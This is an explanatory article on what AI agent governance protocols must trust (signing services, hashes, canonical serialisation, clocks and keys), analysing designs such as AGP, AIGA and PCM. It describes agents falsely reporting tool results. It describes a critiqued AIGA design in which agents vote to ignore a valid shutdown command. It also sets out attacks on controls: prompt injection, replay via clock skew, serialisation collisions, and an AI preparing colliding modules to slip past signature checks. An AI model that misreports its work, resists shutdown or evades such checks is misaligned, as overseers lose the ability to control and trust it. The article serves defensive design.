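# The trusted computing base of AI agent governance: serialisation, hashing, signatures, time and keys

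## What a governance protocol for AI agents promises, and what it has to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as paying an invoice, editing a file or writing to another agent, and ordinary software carries them out. A governance protocol is a set of rules and message formats that people use to grant an agent permissions, and that software uses to check the agent's requests against those permissions and record the results in a log. The protocol is meant to limit what an agent may do, and to let an auditor establish afterwards what it did and on whose authority.

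Both aims depend on components that the protocol assumes will work. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge permissions, and a one-hour limit can run long or short if the clock that measures it is wrong. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base (TCB) for the set of components whose failure can break a guarantee. The guarantee should still hold even if everything outside the TCB misbehaves.

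### From a permission to a record

Most published protocols follow roughly the same sequence. Someone issues a grant, a signed permission that states which agent may do what, within which limits and until when. The agent makes a request. Software that the agent does not control checks the request against the grant and the organisation's rules, and sometimes asks a person. The action then either goes ahead or doesn't, and the software writes a record, a signed statement that a request, decision, approval or result took place. Terms vary widely. For example, some authors call a grant a mandate or a capability token, and many call a record a receipt.

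BIAN, the Banking Industry Architecture Network, maintains one such protocol, the Agent Governance Protocol (AGP). BIAN's *How it works* describes an agent that is about to pay a vendor $125,000. The agent first registers a task, naming itself, its intended outcome and a risk level. It then presents a capability token that covers payments up to $200,000. A policy engine compares the payment with the organisation's rules. Because the amount exceeds the $100,000 threshold for automatic approval, the engine returns "require approval", and the agent waits while a human controller reviews the vendor, the amount and the policy result. Once the controller approves, a single signed object bundles the task, token, policy result and approval, and the server checks all of it before it allows the payment and writes to its log. If anything is missing, or someone has revoked the token, the server blocks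 the payment. Engineers call this failing closed, which means that the system refuses an action when it cannot complete a needed check.

According to BIAN's *AGP — Agent Governance Protocol*, the service that would carry out an instruction checks with the AGP server again just before acting, in case a token has expired or someone has revoked it in the meantime. BIAN describes version 0.9 as a stable draft and supplies a reference server and 224 conformance tests with it.

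*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) puts the gate next to the agent instead. AIGA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Aylward submitted it as an individual, with an expiry date of 30 July 2026, and it has no standing as a standard. A component called the kernel intercepts every critical operation, such as running code or opening a network connection, and looks for a stored policy that covers it. If it finds none, it queries a regional server, the Authority, which returns ALLOW, DENY or DEFER_TO_HUMAN. The kernel enforces and logs the decision. Aylward's sample policy approves payments up to $1,000, sends larger ones to a finance review board and denies all cryptocurrency transactions. Agents in the two lowest risk tiers may work offline indefinitely,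 those in the middle tier for an hour on stored approvals, those in the next tier for five minutes, and those in the highest not at all.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a similar gate for dealings between businesses. One check covers identity, permission scope, the delegation chain and policy before an action can change anything.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), short for Proof-Carrying Messages, addresses the case in which one agent asks another to act. The receiving agent checks the sender's claims against records that a separate service wrote, and it can do so without contacting anyone.

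| | BIAN (AGP) | Aylward (AIGA) | Ghosh (PCM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | capability token | stored policy, or a token from the Authority | chain of grants that starts with a person's approval |
| What checks the request | the server, then the service that acts | the kernel, with the Authority | the signing service, then the receiver |
| Person's part | approval artifact | review board | approval record |
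| Record | receipt and ledger event | signed audit-log entry | log record with a proof that it is in the log |

### The trusted computing base

The idea comes from American work on military computers that people with different security clearances had to share. In 1972 a study by James P. Anderson & Co. for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, an abstract component that sits between programs and data and enforces the rules on who may use what. Any real implementation had to be tamper-proof, invoked on every access, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

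By 1979 the MITRE Corporation had a report by G. H. Nibaldi titled *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base*. The US Department of Defense (1985) then built its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (first edition August 1983), which engineers call the Orange Book, around the term. In the Orange Book's definition, the TCB takes in every mechanism, whether in software, firmware or hardware, that a computer relies on to enforce its security policy. Few commercial products contained the kind of small, separate guard Anderson had in mind, and the broader term let the Department evaluate the rest too, even when the TCB was the entire operating system.

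Under the definition, correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In an agent protocol, these parameters include the limits in a grant. If a manager means $200 but types $2,000, the agent can pay out too much even when every component works as designed.

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, extended the idea to networks of computers, and their version fits agent protocols more closely. They described the base as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as against "a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security". They argued that the base can be small because a very simple algorithm can check the evidence that justifies a request, even if gathering that evidence takes database searches and calls to distant servers. Only that algorithm,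 the encryption mechanism and the keys need to be in the base. A verifier can fetch a signed message from an untrusted disk over an untrusted network and still be confident about who signed it.

They added that a broken component outside the base may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but must never cause it to grant access it should have refused. An attacker who controls the network between two agents can therefore stop every legitimate refund, but should not be able to produce an illegitimate one.

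In this vocabulary, a component is "trusted" if its failure can hurt you, and "trustworthy" if it is unlikely to fail and somebody can produce evidence for this. A component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. For example, a signing service that one engineer wrote in a hurry and nobody has reviewed is trusted as soon as grants depend on it.

The Department of Defense observed that it gets harder to gain confidence in a trusted computing base as its code grows. When a vendor added protection to a finished system, the base included most of that system, and evaluators could only test it. No test of something so complex is exhaustive, so such products went into the lower evaluation classes. Systems designed around a compact base allowed formal analysis and could qualify for the higher classes. In *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, Lampson (2006) reduced the advice to keeping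 the base small and simple and validating each component carefully.

A protocol's own label is a poor guide to the size of its trusted computing base (TCB). Aylward applies the term only to the kernel. But the kernel lets an action through when the Authority returns ALLOW, and the Authority contains an agent registry, a policy engine, an approval service and a certification authority. A compromised Authority could approve a harmful action while the kernel worked correctly. Aylward lists this threat and requires two or more regions to agree on high-risk approvals, which reduces dependence on any one server. The Authority still belongs in the TCB for ordinary approvals.

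BIAN states that nobody can bypass AGP's checks "from outside the server", so the trusted computing base includes the server, its configuration and its administrators. Authentication is optional on the reference server, and BIAN describes running without it as useful for development. In the sample code for the $125,000 payment, a single client logged in as the finance agent both registers the task and creates the capability token, naming the treasury controller as the grantor. An agent with such a login in production could write its own permission, unless the server had some other way to confirm who granted it.

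### Why the agent stays outside the base

These designs all treat the agent as something to check. Aylward places the AI model in an "untrusted" application layer, and BIAN's *What is AGP?* describes enforcement that operates independently of the AI system. Ghosh gives three reasons for the choice.

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Researchers call this prompt injection. Language models also sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so an agent's report is weak evidence even when nobody has attacked the agent. Agents also work in chains, so a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for the agents after it.

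Anderson's third requirement is also a reason to keep large language models out of the trusted computing base. Nobody can yet analyse one completely enough to say how it will respond to every input, so a base that included one would fail the requirement however carefully engineers built the rest.

Proving who sent a message does not solve this, because the sender is the party in doubt. If agent A holds its own signing key and has accepted an attacker's instructions, it will put a valid signature on a false statement. Ghosh therefore keeps signing keys away from agents and sorts evidence by who reported it. An agent's own report that it ran a tool successfully never counts as proof, but a report to the signing service from a separate executor that ran the tool can. The labels that agents choose can also mislead. An agent may name a call "refund-81-approved" when the call only read a file,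 so approval of that call is not evidence that a refund was approved.

Ghosh tested the effect on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them false. Plain A2A, Google's standard for messages between agents, accepted all 712. PCM accepted 10, each citing a result that had been true but no longer held, such as a test suite that passed before someone changed the code. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the exact gap deserves some caution. PCM's advantage is hard to doubt, though, because plain A2A gives a receiver no way to reject a well-formed false message. The test mostly assumed an honest signing service, so it measures what happens when the agent fails but the trusted computing base is intact.

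Even when the agent is kept outside the trusted computing base, an attacker who hijacks it can still request anything its grants allow, so those grants set the limit on the damage.

AIGA puts models back into the trusted base at two points. A council of five AI systems reviews proposed changes to an agent, and the Authority approves a change automatically if enough of them rate it low-risk. In the higher risk tiers, agents that judge a valid shutdown command to be anomalous may vote on it, and if more than 75% of them reject the command, the fleet ignores it and goes into a restricted mode. Aylward intends the vote as a defence against a compromised Authority. But by the definition above, it makes the voting agents part of the base for the guarantee that a shutdown order takes effect, and they are open to the same steering that was the reason for excluding the agent from the base.

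### The basic tools

A handful of tools recur in nearly every protocol of this kind.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, which PCM uses, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one refund request or a year of logs. A small change in the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so a digest can be used to identify the data.

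A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The owner computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check links the message to a key but not yet to a person or organisation, so a verifier (the party or program doing the checking) must obtain the public key from somewhere other than the message. A public key that a verifier accepts in advance is a trust anchor.

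Hashing and signing work on bytes, and the same facts can be encoded as bytes in many ways. `{"amount": 12000, "order": 81}` and `{"order": 81, "amount": 12000}` describe the same refund, but they have different digests, and a signature on one fails on the other. A canonical serialisation is a rule that gives each data object exactly one accepted byte string. Many agent protocols use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers and text.

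A log is a list of records that the operator may only add to. In AIGA, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so a later change to an old entry breaks the chain. PCM uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each record, then hashes the digests together in pairs until one root digest remains. A short list of digests can then prove that a record is in the log (about 20 digests for a million records). A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length and root digest at one moment. Some deployments add a witness, an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the history the witness saw before.

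A timestamp records when something happened, often according to the signing machine's own clock. A timestamp authority is a separate service that signs a digest together with the time the digest arrived. Timestamps are used to enforce expiry and to help prevent replay, in which someone resends a genuine old message to repeat its effect. Protocols usually add a nonce, a value that the sender or signing service uses only once, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

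A hardware security module (HSM) signs with a private key that stays inside the device. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report which program is running. Aylward requires the AIGA kernel to run in one of these or in equivalent certified infrastructure.

### A refund of $120

Ghosh combines these tools in an example. Alice, who works for a shop, gives agent A approval for refunds of up to $200 on order 81. The approval lasts one hour, and agent A may not pass it on. Agent A then asks agent B, which handles payments, to refund $120 on that order. B has to decide offline, using only the message and what it already holds.

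A signing service holds the private keys, decides what to sign and writes the log. Before A sends anything, the service records Alice's answer and signs a grant with her terms: amount at most 20,000 cents, order equal to 81, valid for one hour. When A wants its refund, it writes the request, attaches the grant and fetches the record of Alice's approval, with the digests that prove the record is in the log. A cannot sign any of this, so it hands the message to the signing service, which confirms that the request comes from A, adds an identifier, the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message.

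B now checks the signature against a public key it stored earlier. It also checks that the approval record is in the log and matches the grant, that 12,000 is no more than 20,000, that the order number is 81, that the hour has not run out, and that it has not already acted on this message. If every check passes, B pays.

If B works offline and Alice changes her mind after twenty minutes, B cannot find out, whereas a service that queried an AGP server before paying would learn of the revocation. Lampson and colleagues described this tradeoff in 1992: a short lifetime limits how long outdated information can do harm, but it requires checking the source more often, and a source that is both highly secure and always reachable is hard to build. In the refund example, the one-hour lifetime limits the damage.

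B's decision to pay depends on each of these links:

- Alice gave the approval herself, and the terms in the grant are the ones she meant.
- The signing service and B turn the same record into the same bytes.
- The hash function gives different records different digests.
- Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.
- The clocks of the signing service and of B agree closely enough to measure an hour.
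- Only the signing service can use its private key, and the public key that B stored is really the matching one.
- The signing service follows its own rules: it records only approvals that people gave, signs A's requests only in A's name, and lets no agent write to the log.
- B's checking program is correct, and B keeps a reliable memory of the messages it has already acted on.

The list does not include agent A, the network that carried the message, or the disk that stored it. Any of them can prevent the refund, but if the eight links hold, none can make B pay more than $200, refund a different order, or act twice on the same message.

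## Listing the assumptions behind each guarantee

The eight links behind the refund explain one decision to pay. A protocol usually makes several promises, and they rest on different components. A wrong clock can let an expired grant through, for example, but it can't change a record that is already in the log. An auditor therefore needs a separate list for each promise. The procedure has four steps:

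1. Write the guarantee as a sentence that a test could show to be false.
2. Name every component that could make the sentence false by misbehaving.
3. For each component, write down what it must do, or what an attacker must be unable to do to it.
4. Write down what the sentence leaves out, especially anything a reader might think it includes.

"The log is tamper-evident" fails at step 1 because it leaves open who would notice a change and how. A testable version is "If anyone changes a record, a verifier who already holds a checkpoint covering that record will reject the changed version." *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test of this kind on PunkGo, a program that logs what agents do on a personal computer. Zhang logged five actions, edited the third directly in the database, and found that its proof no longer matched the original root digest.

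For step 2, it helps to ask whether the sentence would still be true if each component did the worst it could. It clearly doesn't depend on the agent, the network or the clock. Less obviously, it doesn't depend on the signing service either, which can rewrite its database and sign a new checkpoint, but the verifier still compares the record with the old one. That leaves the serialisation rule, the hash function, the verifier's program and the verifier's copy of the checkpoint. A changed record could pass if two different records could share the same bytes, or if two different byte strings could have the same digest.

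If the guarantee omits the words "who already holds a checkpoint", its list of assumptions must again include trust in the signing service, which could rebuild the whole log and show the verifier only the new version. PunkGo has this weakness against anyone with full control of the machine, an attacker Zhang excludes from the threat model.

Step 3 produces two kinds of assumption. Some are unproven mathematical claims, such as "Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest", which are supported mainly by years of failed attacks. Others are claims about one installation, such as "No agent can read the file that holds the signing key", which an auditor can check. For step 4, the sentence about the log does not cover whether a record was true when the service wrote it, or whether the service left other records out.

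### The assumptions behind PCM

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol from the refund example, makes a good exercise because Ghosh states the assumptions and then proves theorems from them. There are four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a signature in Ed25519, the scheme PCM uses, or find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. PCM also uses a keyed hash, HMAC, to log a sealed version of a tool call's arguments, and nobody can later open the seal to show different arguments.
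- The signing service is honest. It signs messages only in the name of the agent that asks, and it chooses the identifier, time and nonce itself. It numbers and dates each record as it adds it. It marks a tool result as independent only if an authenticated executor or gateway reported it. It records approvals only from people it has authenticated, and network activity only from separate observers. It issues grants only under PCM's rules, and it never lets an agent read its keys or write to its log.
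- The executors and gateways that run tools for an agent are honest. They log each call under the right kind of tool, and they report success only if the call succeeded.
- The clocks of the signing service and the receiver agree to within the receiver's replay window, five minutes by default. All copies of a receiver share one memory of the messages they have accepted.

The origin theorem assumes only that the cryptography is secure and the service is honest. If a message's signature passes the check, the service signed exactly that message at the request of the agent named in it. The theorem does not cover whether the message is true or whether an attacker was steering the agent that requested the signature.

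Under the authority theorem, if a message's grants pass the check, then a person approved the terms of the original grant, every later grant in the chain stayed within those terms, the request satisfies the terms of every grant, and the service dated the message before any of the grants expired. The proof relies on the service being honest about the person's approval. But the receiver rechecks that later grants stay within the earlier terms, so it would reject a wider grant that the service signed because of a bug. The theorem doesn't cover revocation because PCM 0.1 has none. A grant lasts until it expires, which can take up to 24 hours.

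### Following one proof

The evidence theorem shows where the assumptions do their work. If a record's proof passes the check, the service really added that record to its log, at the stated position and for the sender's own session. Ghosh's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The checkpoint carries a valid signature. Nobody can forge one, so the service signed it. PCM's formats also prevent a signature on a message or grant from passing as a signature on a checkpoint.
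2. An honest service signs a checkpoint only if the root digest in it is the log's real one.
3. The digests supplied with the record lead from it to that root. If the service had logged something else at that position, two different inputs would have to share a digest somewhere along the path, and by assumption nobody can find such a pair.
4. The record's digest is therefore the one in the log. By collision resistance the bytes are the same too, and since the canonical form (JCS) never gives two different objects the same bytes, so is the record.
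5. The receiver compares the session named in the record with the one named in the message, which works if the receiver's own program is correct.

None of the clauses about the honest service covers step 2. They say how it numbers records and whom it signs for, but the list also needs a clause saying that it signs checkpoints only for its actual log. Ghosh infers this from the general idea of honesty, which is reasonable in a proof. But an engineer who checked only the listed clauses could approve a service that alters old records and signs a fresh checkpoint over the result.

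The other problem is that none of Ghosh's proofs cites the assumption that executors are honest. The theorem establishes that a record is genuine, but the receiver must rely on the executor for whether the tests in that record passed. If the executor reports passes for tests that never ran, the receiver will believe a false report even though the theorem holds. A designer who worked only from the theorem could easily leave the executor out of the trusted computing base.

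A genuine record can be out of date even if the executor is honest. It also can't show that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

### Two minutes fast

The replay guarantee depends on clocks, although the evidence theorem does not. Ghosh proves that a receiver accepts each message at most once, even if it restarts and loses its memory. The receiver stores the nonces of recent messages and rejects any message dated outside the five-minute window. If its memory for a sender fills up, it drops the earliest arrivals and rejects anything dated no later than the messages it dropped. After a restart with an empty memory, it rejects anything dated before the restart.

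The restart rule fails if the signing service's clock runs ahead. Suppose the clock is two minutes fast, so at 12:00 the service signs a refund request and dates it 12:02. Agent B pays, then crashes and restarts at 12:01 with an empty memory. Someone resends the message. Its date is later than the restart and within five minutes of B's clock, so B pays again.

The two clocks never differed by more than the window, so the clock assumption held. Ghosh excludes this case by requiring, in the theorem itself, that the timestamp is never later than the receiver's clock when the message first arrives. Anyone who copied only the four assumptions into a checklist would miss this condition. The proof also takes for granted that the receiver's clock never moves backwards.

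The guarantee also applies only to messages, so it does not prevent a second refund on the same order. Agent A can have the service sign another request for the same $120, with a new nonce, and B's replay check will let it through. Alice's grant caps each request at $200 but sets no limit on the total, so A could collect $240 within the hour unless B tracks what it has already refunded on order 81. For single-use permissions, Ghosh suggests a field unique to the request, such as a request number. B would then have to refuse any request whose number matched one it had already paid.

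### What other designs state and omit

Most designs in this field are published as preprints, and others, such as Aylward's AIGA, as individual Internet-Drafts without IETF endorsement. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found no broadly adopted standard for audit formats. Authors have no common template for listing their assumptions, so they do it in very different ways.

Zhang lists four assumptions: PunkGo's core program (the kernel) is correct, the hardware works, agents are untrusted, and SHA-256 is collision-resistant. The list omits signatures, keys and clocks, although PunkGo signs its checkpoints and can time out a request for approval. A more serious problem is that Zhang aims for a complete record of every action an agent takes on its owner's machine, but the property Zhang argues for covers only actions that the agent submits to the kernel and that pass the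 kernel's permission and budget checks. Agents run commands themselves and report the results afterwards. The kernel does not check whether these reports are true, and PunkGo has no record of a command that an agent runs but does not report.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a central Provider registers agents and enforces their owners' rules on who may contact them. Its assumptions cover logins, network encryption, unforgeable signatures and a Provider that follows the protocol, but not clocks, even though access tokens expire. This omission does little harm because the agent that issues a token also checks it, so no two clocks have to agree.

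Syros and colleagues also assume that attackers do not obtain secret keys. This assumption is harder to apply, because each agent stores its own keys and the threat model includes compromised agents that share their keys with others. It can hold only for the keys of uncompromised agents.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) covers the case where an agent halts and a person must sign a decision about whether it may resume. The theorems have the right form, stating that no efficient attacker can forge such a decision except with negligible probability. They do not cover an attacker who has stolen the person's key.

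The verifier also rejects keys that were revoked before the halt, but it takes the time of the halt from the system that halted. Someone who held a revoked key and controlled that system could backdate the halt to a moment before the revocation. A freshness check limits how far the halt can be backdated, which was 300 seconds in Fernandez's tests. None of the theorems puts a condition on the halted system's clock.

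He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, come closest to a full list. Their system checks, when an agent's change reaches a database, that the data, evidence and permissions behind it still hold. They assume:

- a serialisation that never gives two objects the same bytes
- a hash function for which nobody can find a collision, or a second input that matches a given digest
- unforgeable signatures, with each key tied to a declared role
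- trusted software that captures every input the agent sees.

They have four ways to keep an outside fact valid until the change is final, and only one of these requires a bound on clock error. They also state that a seal proves which component sealed the contents and that the contents are unchanged, but not that they are true or still current.

Changing the design can change which components belong on the list. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt and publishes it to a log countersigned by witnesses. The agent's owner then has to trust the receiving service instead of the agent or the company that runs it. Calls to services that issue no receipts go unrecorded.

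### Testing the claim that AI cannot break a mechanism

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this group. They argue that, under their premises, "this mechanism cannot be broken by AI", even a malicious one with what they call infinite intelligence.

The main example is a self-driving car. A rule enforcement module sits between the AI and the steering, brakes and motors, and replaces any command that breaks the rules with a safe one. People sign the module and the rules on offline computers, and the car's controller checks both signatures before it loads anything. In the proof, passing the signature check means that the loaded module has the same digest as the signed one. Equal digests mean equal inputs, so it is the same module. The same reasoning applies to the rules. A correct module with adequate rules issues only acceptable commands.

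The weak step is "equal digests mean equal inputs". In their text, Wang and colleagues describe collision resistance and allow for a negligible chance of failure. In the proof, though, the premise is a formula with no such allowance:

hash(x) = hash(y) ↔ x = y, for all x and y

No hash function with a fixed-length output gives every possible file a different digest. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and there are 2²⁶⁴ possible 33-byte files, so on average 256 of those files share each digest. A proof that assumes unique digests therefore proves nothing about a system that uses such a function.

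The premise should instead be computational: no attacker with feasible computing power can find two different inputs with the same digest, except with negligible probability. The step then becomes "either the loaded module is the signed one, or someone has found another file with the same digest". The conclusion has the same exception and holds only against attackers with limited computing power, because an attacker with unlimited power could try files until one matched.

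Wang and colleagues rely on a limit of this kind. They argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every key, and calculate that eight billion 128-core processors would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to find a 256-bit one. That figure assumes there is no better method, and for some attacks there is one. An AI that helped to write the module could prepare a harmless version and a harmful version with the same digest before anyone signed. For SHA-256 this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 3.5 billion years on the same imaginary hardware at one attempt per clock cycle. This is still out of reach, but it assumes the attacker uses the best general method now known. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a more intelligent attacker should be good at finding shortcuts.

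The proof also has no premise that signatures can't be forged. In its formulas, every signature is the output of the signing function under some private key, so forgery by other means can't occur in the model.

The operating system is a larger gap. A signature check at startup shows that the controller loaded the signed operating system, but that system may still have exploitable bugs. Under the threat model, the AI knows every vulnerability, and the prototype runs Linux. An AI that took over the running system could control the brakes without changing any digest.

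The experiments do not test this assumption, because none of them attacked Linux itself. The module corrected route-planning errors by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and raised the model's success rate on the largest maps from 10% to 100%. Linux blocked altered files from loading and stopped another program from opening the port to the actuators.

A defensible version of the claim would rest on four assumptions: the AI can attack only through software and the network, the rules are adequate, the controller's software has no exploitable flaw, and the signing keys stay secret. If all four hold, an attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible probability of getting a forbidden command to the actuators. That is still a useful guarantee. Most of the engineering effort would go into meeting the third assumption, that the controller's software has no exploitable flaw.

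### What a genuine record leaves open

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes what each mechanism can support and its limits. A canonical form and a digest support integrity, meaning that the stored record matches the one somebody committed to earlier. A signature supports provenance, meaning that a particular key signed the record. Lodging the digest with an outside service, which Brömme calls anchoring, supports the claim that the record existed by a given time. None of these mechanisms establishes that the record is true, that the signer had the authority to approve, or that the log is complete.

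In Brömme's example, an analyst approves a step that an agent wants to take. The record gives the time as 15:55, carries the analyst's signature, and goes to an outside service in a later batch. Brömme describes such evidence with six entries:

- Event: the approval.
- Property: evidence that somebody recorded an approval.
- Mechanism: the signed record, its place in the sequence and the anchored digest.
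- Assumptions: the analyst's key is valid, the logging works, and the analyst's role and the policy then in force are on file.
- Limitation: the evidence does not by itself establish that the analyst was authorised, or that the approval was wise or legally sufficient.
- Threat scope: someone later denies or alters the approval.

The approval time of 15:55 comes from the local machine. If the agent acted at 16:00 and the outside service received the digest at 16:30, the anchor can't show that the approval came before the action.

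Completeness is harder still to verify, because a missing record doesn't cause the checks on the other records to fail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent's log contains only three of the four emails that an independent gateway recorded. All three records could have valid signatures and proofs, and an auditor who looked only at the log would not detect the missing email.

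Brömme proposes the measure C = M / N, where N is the number of events that the rules require someone to record and M is the number of those with a validated record. Suppose the rules require a record for every email, the gateway counts four emails, and the agent's own log has validated records for three. If the auditor takes N from the gateway, C is 3/4. If the auditor takes N from the agent's log, C is 3/3 and the missing record goes unnoticed. N therefore has to come from an independent source. Even then, C = 1 shows only that the expected records exist, since an email that bypassed the gateway would not be counted in N.

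### Guarantees and the components they need

The table applies the procedure to a protocol like PCM. "Yes" means that a failure of the component could make the guarantee false. "Keys" covers both keeping private keys secret and giving the verifier the right public keys. Every guarantee also depends on a correct verifier program. PCM signs whole messages. If a protocol signs message digests instead, its guarantee about who made the request also depends on the hash function.

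| Guarantee | Serialisation | Hash | Signature | Clock | Keys | Signing service | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record has not changed since a checkpoint the verifier already holds | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | the verifier's copy of the checkpoint |
| The named agent requested exactly this message | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | |
| The signing service logged this record at this position | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | |
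| The tool call in the record really succeeded | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | an honest executor |
| A person approved limits that cover this request, and they had not expired | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | reliable identification of that person |
| The receiver accepts each message at most once | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | the receiver's memory of past messages |
| The record existed by a given time | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | an honest timestamp authority, whose signature, clock and keys these are |
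| Every action that requires a record has one | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | an independent list of those actions |

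## Fixing the exact bytes: canonical serialisation

Alice approves a refund of up to $200 on order 81. Software encodes her decision as a string of bytes, the signing service signs those bytes, and agent B acts on its own software's interpretation of them. The signature shows that the bytes have not changed since they were signed, but not that they match what Alice approved or that B's software interprets them correctly.

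Units are part of the translation. The number 12000 means $120 only if both sides count in cents. In PCM, Ghosh handles this with a schema, a short document that gives the type of each field, including the currency and unit of an amount. Every request names its schema by digest, so nobody can redefine the field without changing the signed bytes. The rest of the translation is serialisation, which turns structured data into bytes, and parsing, which turns them back. All eight guarantees in the table above depend on the translation.

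### One object, one accepted code

Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, states the requirement with two functions. An encoder, enc, turns an object into bytes, and a decoder, dec, turns bytes into an object. For every object x:

dec⁻¹({x}) = {enc(x)}

The left side is the set of all byte strings that the decoder accepts as x. Under this uniqueness condition, its only member is the string that the encoder produces. The condition can fail in two ways, with very different consequences.

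One object can have several codes, like the refund request with its two fields in either order. Usually this only blocks legitimate messages, but it becomes dangerous when software uses the bytes to recognise what it has already processed. If B stored the digest of each paid request's text as received, it would treat a copy with one extra space as a new request and pay twice. PCM avoids this because B stores the nonce, which is inside the signed data.

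The other failure is that several objects share one code, which lets false messages through. Suppose a protocol signed the order number and the amount in cents, joined with nothing between them. A refund of $120 on order 81 and a refund of $1,120 on order 8 would both give `8112000`. Anyone with a signature for the small refund could present it as a signature for the large one, and the check would pass.

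An encoder that always gives the same output for the same input is deterministic, but its encoding is canonical only if the decoder accepts exactly one code for each value. In Brömme's example, an encoder always writes one half as "1/2", but the decoder also accepts "2/4". The documentation for Protocol Buffers, Google's widely used binary format, warns that its deterministic output is not canonical. An auditor can test for this problem by looking for a second encoding that the decoder accepts as the same object. Only running the encoder twice and comparing the results will miss it.

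### JCS on the refund request

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, applies to JSON, the text format of the refund request. It builds on how JavaScript writes JSON. The document is informational and not an internet standard, but it sets firm requirements for implementers.

Suppose agent A writes the refund arguments like this:

```
{ "order": 81,
  "amount": 1.2e4 }
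```

JCS then works as follows:

1. Parse the text and refuse it if an object contains the same field name twice, if a string is not valid Unicode, or if a number does not fit a double. A double is the 64-bit floating-point format that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers.
2. Drop all whitespace between the parts.
3. Write each number in JavaScript's standard form, which uses just enough digits to read back as the same double. Here `1.2e4` becomes `12000`. Elsewhere `4.50` would become `4.5`, and `1E30` would become `1e+30`.
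4. Write each string with its characters as they are, and escape only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. An escaped letter such as `\u0041` becomes a plain `A`.
5. Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects. Leave the order of lists alone.
6. Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

The result is `{"amount":12000,"order":81}`, which is these 27 bytes in hexadecimal:

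```
7b 22 61 6d 6f 75 6e 74 22 3a 31 32 30 30 30 2c
22 6f 72 64 65 72 22 3a 38 31 7d
```

PCM signs the whole message, including these arguments. The service removes the signature field, adds a field named `t` with the value `pcm.message.v0` for a message or `pcm.grant.v0` for a grant, and applies JCS. Because these values differ and senders may not include a `t` field themselves, a signature on a grant can never pass as a signature on a message. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) uses the same technique in a protocol that attaches signed statements to the responses of language-model services. It puts a label such as `AEX-REQ-V1` in front of the canonical bytes.

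JCS sorts field names by their UTF-16 encoding, which JavaScript uses internally, and this order differs from UTF-8 order for some characters. For example, JCS puts a grinning-face emoji before the Hebrew letter dalet with a dot, while a UTF-8 sort puts it after. English field names sort the same way under both rules, so ordinary tests won't catch an implementation that uses the wrong one. The Internet-Draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) requires JCS order inside each object and UTF-8 order for the list of fields that go into a Merkle tree.

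A specification must also state exactly which object it canonicalises. Farley's draft allows two layouts for a record: the signature covers only a `payload` object in the newer one and the whole record minus the signature in the older one. A verifier that applies the wrong rule rejects genuine records. Sam Gardner noticed that one passage in an earlier revision described signing a SHA-256 digest of the canonical bytes, while others described signing the bytes directly. Michael Msebenzi later found another contradiction about the signed bytes by building an independent verifier and recomputing the results. Building a second verifier from the text alone is probably the best test of a serialisation rule.

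### Inputs that need an explicit rule

JCS specifies most details of the format, but it can only process the parser's output. Several inputs cause problems before or around canonicalisation.

| Input | What can go wrong | Result of careless handling | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` appears twice, with different values | one parser keeps the first value, another the last | a false message can pass | refuse the message |
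| `1` and `1.0` | same bytes under JCS, but some programs treat them as different types | an honest message fails | let the schema decide |
| `true` and `1` | different bytes under JCS, but equal in some programming languages | a false message can pass | compare canonical bytes |
| `9007199254740993` | a double rounds it to `9007199254740992` | a false message can pass | refuse it, or send long numbers as strings |
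| "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | they look identical but have different bytes | an honest message fails, or a look-alike name passes | choose one form before signing |
| `null`, an empty string, or no field at all | three different byte strings for "nothing here" | an honest message fails | allow exactly one |
| `1e400` | too large for a double, so one parser reports an error and another reads infinity | two verifiers disagree | refuse the message |

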